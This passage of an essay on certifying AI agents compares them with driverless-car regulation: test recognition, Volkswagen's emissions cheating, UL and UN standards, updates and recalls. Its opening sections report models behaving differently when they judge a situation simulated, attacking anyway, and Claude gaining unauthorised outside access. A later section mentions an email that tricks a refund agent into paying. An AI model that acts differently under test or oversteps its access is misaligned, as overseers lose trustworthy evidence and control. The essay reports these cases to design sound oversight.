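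In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people, so its belief in a simulation cannot fully explain its behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence, even when the model thinks the situation is simulated.

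The shop therefore learns something worrying if the refund agent tries to email a stranger during a simulation, but if the agent never tries, the shop learns less than it would from a clean record in real use.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

Carmakers have also deliberately made cars behave differently in tests than on the road. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software that detected official emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed and the air pressure. The software turned on the full emission controls only during tests, and on the road the diesel cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

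People at Volkswagen wrote test recognition into the software, so investigators could look for the code and ask who had approved it. A language model may recognise a test without any such code, because it has learned to notice implausible names, convenient coincidences or tasks that resemble published benchmarks. Regulators could forbid Volkswagen's code, but they could hardly forbid a model from noticing these signs, so a standard for agents would have to limit how much an agent's behaviour differs between tests and real use.

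A certifier can learn more from how the deception was discovered. Researchers at West Virginia University measured the cars' emissions on ordinary roads and found them far higher than in the laboratory. They did not need access to the software. The European Union later added on-road tests to its approval process, so a good laboratory result was no longer enough.

### Evidence to replace the premise

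A certifier could start by running the same task with more and fewer signs that it is a test and comparing the results, as peralice did. A large difference would be a reason to distrust the agent's other test results. A small difference would be weaker evidence for trusting them, because the agent might respond to signs the certifier had not thought of. Reading the agent's written reasoning would not rule out that it had recognised the test, since Anthropic found that Mythos 5 did not always mention when it had.

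The closest equivalent to the on-road emissions test is to check real decisions after the agent has made them. The shop already does this when staff recheck 300 randomly chosen decisions a month. The agent is handling real customers' emails, and nobody chooses the sample until later, so there is no separate test to recognise. Before switching models, the shop could also let the new one read live emails for a month while staff make the actual decisions. Neither method would reveal much about rare events or attacks that nobody has tried yet.

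Developers can search records on a much larger scale. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The instructions had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. Anthropic later searched roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review 9.2 million of them, and found no other cases as severe. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed a set containing one of the four cases. Most companies that use agents have far fewer records, but they could search all of them.

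The maker of the general assistant would find it harder to check real use. It would need users' permission to read their private tasks, and often only the user could say whether the assistant had done what they wanted. For most tasks, the maker would still depend on tests that the assistant might recognise. The maker should therefore rely more on limits that apply whether or not the assistant recognises a test, such as the card issuer's monthly cap.

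## What is certified, by whom, and what happens after an update

The card issuer's spending cap still works after the assistant's developer replaces the underlying model, but test results for the old model may be weak evidence about the new one. A certificate that covered both the cap and the test results would be partly out of date after the first such update. The designer of an agent certificate therefore has to decide what it covers, who issues it and when it expires.

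### UL 4600 as guidance

UL Standards & Engagement (ULSE) offers UL 4600 as guidance, and both Waymo and Aurora refer to it in documents about their safety cases. UL Solutions, which sells testing and certification under the UL name, puts more emphasis on certificates. Its *Applying Automotive AI Safety Lessons to Robotics and Automation* describes UL 4600 as supporting "both certification and self-assessment". The two descriptions are compatible because an outside firm can offer to certify conformity with a voluntary standard. But a company that refers to UL 4600 may not have had anyone check its conformity, and a buyer of software agents could easily mistake the reference for certification.

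Regulators need more than guidance because two officials who examine the same safety case should reach the same decision. In May 2025, Koopman proposed in *Autonomous System Safety* that UL 4600 be adapted into a regulatory standard by making it "objective and repeatable". Parts of it would convert easily, since any official can confirm that a safety case reports the rates of false positives and false negatives. Officials would find it much harder to agree on whether the tests resembled real use, or on a threshold for acceptable risk, which UL 4600 leaves to the maker. For the refund agent, an official could confirm that the code blocks a $201 payment, but two officials might disagree about whether last year's emails are a fair sample of next year's.

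### The UN and Chinese rules

Governments have started to write safety cases into vehicle law. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle regulation adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving systems. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) lists the main duties. The manufacturer must have an audited safety management system (procedures for finding and controlling hazards) throughout the driving system's life. It must show that its test environments are credible and that the system poses no unreasonable risk, then monitor and report the system's performance on the road. Vehicles must also record safety-relevant data.

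The system must also drive at least as well as a competent human driver, which is a stricter requirement than matching the average driver.

A co-chair of the group that drafted the rules told the forum in March that the rules rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring in use than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reproduces this account from the forum's session reports. Tests remain part of the evidence, and GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists virtual tests, track tests and tests on real roads.

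The forum adopted identical requirements under two treaties, which differ on mutual recognition, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). Under a 1958 agreement with 62 parties, a company can sell a vehicle produced in one member country in the others without further checks. The United States, China and Canada voted under a 1998 agreement, which has no such provision. An official of the UN working party expected the rules to enter into force in January 2027, although UN News gave a date about a month after the vote. The 1958 version, UN Regulation 185, covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light four-wheeled vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

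Mutual recognition puts a heavy burden on the authority that grants the first approval. During the drafting, Switzerland asked whether the provision on authorities' competence would also apply to countries that accept another country's approval. The British representative replied that it would apply only to the authority granting the approval. A similar arrangement for agents would avoid much duplicated work, because a developer can offer the general assistant in 60 countries on the same day. But the developer could apply to the least demanding authority, so the participating countries would have to agree on how to check each other's work.

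China has gone further towards detailed national rules. China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that a mandatory standard released in August takes effect on 1 July 2027. It covers level 3 vehicles, which drive themselves but can require a person to take over, and level 4 vehicles. Manufacturers must maintain safety assurance throughout the product's life and carry out simulation, field and road tests. The standard also sets requirements for informing users, to prevent misuse and abuse. China's representative told the UN working party in January that the national rule builds on the UN draft and adds more detailed provisions.

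### American law and the word "develops"

The United States supported the UN rules, but Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) explains that they have no legal force there unless NHTSA writes them into its own regulations. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, says in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) that the agency is instead planning a list of "behavioral competencies" with tests to measure them. American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and Morrison wants a maker to "know with certainty whether or not the vehicle meets the requirements". The agency hopes to finish its rules before President Trump's term ends.

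Fixed tests would solve the problem of officials who disagree, but they would cover only the situations that the rule's writers had thought of, and an agent's developer could train its model on the published tests. A certifier of the refund agent could keep its test emails secret and replace them regularly, but carmakers could reasonably object to a legal requirement they were not allowed to read.

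Congress is considering the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026. According to PolicyRisk's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), the bill would require a safety case for each version of a driving system before the maker sells or imports it. The case would cover hardware, software, the operational design domain, hazards and cybersecurity, among other topics. The Secretary of Transportation would have to issue a detailed rule by 30 September 2027.

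Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* quotes a clause that would stop states from banning the sale of a self-driving system "if the manufacturer develops a safety case". In The Regulatory Review's *The Road Ahead for Autonomous Vehicle Regulation*, Mark Fagan of the Harvard Kennedy School says that makers would have to submit their safety cases. The difference matters because a company can develop a document that no official ever reads. In testimony on an earlier draft of the bill, Brooks (2026) objected that it would allow commercial deployment without "even minimal safety evaluation by federal authorities". A company that could escape state bans by writing a safety case nobody outside had examined would have a strong motive to produce the empty paperwork that critics already fear.

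The bill's final content is uncertain. Members of the House Energy and Commerce Committee advanced it by 12 votes to 11 in February (Briceno, 2026, *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*), and Covington still described it as a proposal in late June. Representative Bilirakis has offered a replacement for the entire text (U.S. Congress, 2026, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390*).

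A separate bill on autonomous trucks, the BUILD America 250 Act, passed the House transportation committee in May. UL Standards & Engagement describes the bill's central requirement as a safety case showing that an automated truck is at least as safe as one without automation. Covington says the bill would still require a person aboard automated school buses and vehicles carrying hazardous materials. A rule for software agents could similarly require a person's approval for a few dangerous uses, whatever the agent's test results.

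On 26 June NHTSA withdrew AV STEP, a proposed voluntary programme for automated vehicles. The agency noted that few companies seemed likely to join, while safety advocates considered a voluntary programme too limited. A voluntary certificate for agents could also attract few applicants. Developers with weak evidence would have no reason to apply, and careful ones might not pay for an assessment unless customers or insurers asked for it.

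### UL 3115 and a certified energy planner

UL 3115, which UL Solutions published on 31 October 2025, is the closest thing to a general certificate for AI products. It is an "Outline of Investigation", a set of criteria that the company develops for technologies with no established UL standard (UL Solutions, 2025). The assessment covers robustness, reliability, transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness, safety, security and bias. A product that meets the criteria may carry the UL Mark.

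According to UL Solutions' *Building Trust in AI* (2026), a certificate means that a specific version met the requirements for a specific use at one point in time. The company emphasises monitoring and recertification. Its chief scientist, Robert Slone, says that its role is not to declare AI safe in a broad sense, and that it was delivering the service "entirely through document review", with no physical testing.

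One certified product, made by the energy company Qcells, comes close to being an agent. It plans energy use in data centres from weather forecasts, electricity prices and equipment readings. UL Solutions' *Assessing AI Safety of Qcells’ Data Center Energy Management System Control Component* reports that assessors mapped the company's documents to the requirements and audited whether its staff followed the documented processes. The case study also lists stress tests, demonstrations and tests that Qcells performed itself, including tests of how the component behaves during faults.

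This sounds like more than document review. Both accounts may be true if Qcells ran the tests and UL Solutions observed them or examined the results, but a buyer who sees the UL Mark would need to know who did the testing and how much they did.

The Qcells component is also much easier to certify than the general assistant. UL Solutions calls it the first "agentic" energy management system assessed under UL 3115, but operators review and approve each plan before it affects any equipment, which makes it similar to a level 2 car. The assessors could examine the approval step, the logs and the ability to restore an earlier state, all of which would limit the damage from a bad plan. The case study doesn't report how often the system produces bad plans. A certificate for an assistant that pays and sends messages without asking would need to include such a rate, because no operator is there to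 catch the assistant's mistakes.

UL Solutions writes the criteria, sells the assessment and sells advice on adopting AI. In its medical-device business, the company does not advise customers it assesses under several European and other schemes, to avoid conflicts of interest. A scheme for agents should separate advice from certification in the same way, because a certifier that helped write a safety case will find it harder to reject the case.

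### The model, the product or one customer's deployment

A certificate for the general assistant could cover the AI model, the product its maker built on the model, or one customer's deployment, including that customer's accounts, files and permissions. The table compares the three.

| | Model | Product | One customer's deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example of a claim | Hidden instructions in a document succeed in no more than a stated share of attacks | The assistant books the right train on three named sites and cannot spend more than 500 dollars a month | This user's assistant cannot open the folder with the tax records |
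| Who holds most of the evidence | The model's developer | The assistant's maker | The user and the companies that run the user's accounts |
| A new model version | The developer repeats the tests | The maker repeats tests of the assistant's judgement; limits in ordinary code still apply | The same, with a check on this user's own tasks |
| A new tool | The certificate stands but may say little about the new combination | The maker analyses the new hazards and tests again | The certificate lapses if the user connects the tool |
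| A changed instruction | The certificate stands | The maker repeats the tests if it changes the standing instructions | The user or the maker repeats the tests if the user's standing instructions change |

Certifying the model would be efficient, since thousands of products may use it. The developer also holds training records that no customer can reproduce. But the tests of overeager coding agents showed that the same model can behave very differently in different products.

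NHTSA made a similar distinction when it proposed no longer requiring hand or foot brake controls in driverless cars. The cars would still have to stop within the same distance, but the agency treats the choice of when to brake as "an independent question". Similarly, a model certificate could show that a model reads dates accurately without showing that the assistant rechecks the date before paying for a ticket.

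The product is the best main thing to certify, because its maker knows the tools, permissions and standing instructions, which apply to every task, and can test them together. UN Regulation 185 is similar in that it provides for approval of the vehicle with regard to its driving system.

If the model's developer changes the model without notice, the assistant may no longer match its certificate, and the assistant's maker may not realise it. A certifier should therefore require the maker to have a contract in which the developer agrees to give each version a fixed name, announce changes and keep the old version running long enough for the maker to test the new one. A maker that cannot get those terms could run a model on its own computers, where nobody else can change it.

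For the refund agent, the product and the deployment are nearly the same. The shop has the emails, the payment records and the staff to recheck decisions, so an assessor could examine the same agent that customers deal with.

A private user of the general assistant cannot do any of this. The user might connect an employer's shared drive one day and a bank account the next, and no assessor could review such changes for millions of people. The maker's certificate could instead set conditions for each deployment, such as a working spending cap and connections only to approved services. Software could check those conditions and show the user when the certificate no longer applies.

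A certifier should treat an edit to an agent's standing instructions as seriously as a change to its code, even though the edit involves no programming. If the shop added "Be generous to regular customers" to the refund agent's instructions, that could increase wrong payments by more than a new model would. Individual requests should not count as changes, because if they did, the general assistant's certificate would expire after one task.

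### Retesting after an update

The effort needed to repeat the tests depends on how much the certificate covers. Suppose the general assistant's maker certifies 40 uses and wants to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate for each is no more than 1 per cent. That takes about 300 tests per use with no failures, or 12,000 in all. If a person reviews each result in one minute, an update requires 200 hours of review. Monthly updates would require 2,400 hours a year, which is more than one full-time job. Code can check some results, such as the date on a train ticket, but not whether a letter was tactful.

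The maker can save effort by recording what each claim depends on. The spending limit depends on the card issuer, so the evidence for it still holds when the model changes. The success rate for booking trains depends on the model, the browser tool and the standing instructions, so a change to any of them requires new tests. A change to the email tool should not affect that rate, but the maker would need to show that the booking process never uses that tool.

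An audited safety management system, as in the UN rules, could further reduce the certifier's work. The certifier would examine how the maker tests updates and who may approve their release, then let the maker issue routine updates under that procedure. The certifier could inspect a sample of these updates later. The certificate would then partly cover the maker's conduct, so a maker that skipped its own tests could lose the certificate.

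Urgent repairs need separate treatment. A certificate that lapsed with every change would give the shop a reason to delay a repair, even after a fraudster had discovered an email that tricks the refund agent into paying. The certifier could let the shop fix the weakness at once, as long as staff approve every payment until the tests are done.

### Recalls and who could order one

Some problems will appear only after release, whatever the certificate covers, and American vehicle law has a settled procedure for handling them. Companies must report certain crashes, NHTSA can investigate, and a maker that has sold vehicles with a safety defect must recall and repair them. In May 2026, for instance, NHTSA began a preliminary evaluation of the self-driving company Avride after reviewing incident reports and footage of crashes in Texas. The crashes involved changing lanes and responding to vehicles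 or obstacles ahead.

A maker can also restrict where its product operates. Claims Journal reported in July 2026 that Waymo had recalled thousands of cars and suspended freeway driving after its cars drove through construction zones at speed. The suspension kept the cars out of freeway construction zones whether or not the recall fixed the problem.

The general assistant's maker could restrict its product faster than any carmaker could, by switching off the payment tool in every copy within minutes. The model's developer could withdraw the model, and a card issuer could block the assistant's payments. Each can act voluntarily but would lose business by doing so.

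It is less clear who could order makers to act. A private certifier can withdraw its mark but cannot stop the product from running. It could require the maker to agree in advance to disable a dangerous function within 24 hours of a request, although a maker facing an expensive correction might give up the certificate instead. The European Union's AI Act allows authorities to order the correction, withdrawal or recall of an AI system that presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. A series of wrong 60-dollar refunds would probably not qualify, for much the same reason that it causes no "harm" under ISO 21448.

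An order to stop can also create hazards. If the developer withdrew the refund agent's model overnight, the shop's staff would have to handle about 33 requests a day, taking nearly three hours at five minutes each. The general assistant might be halfway through moving a small firm's database when its model was withdrawn. Whoever orders a withdrawal should therefore let agents finish or reverse their current step, unless that step is the dangerous one.
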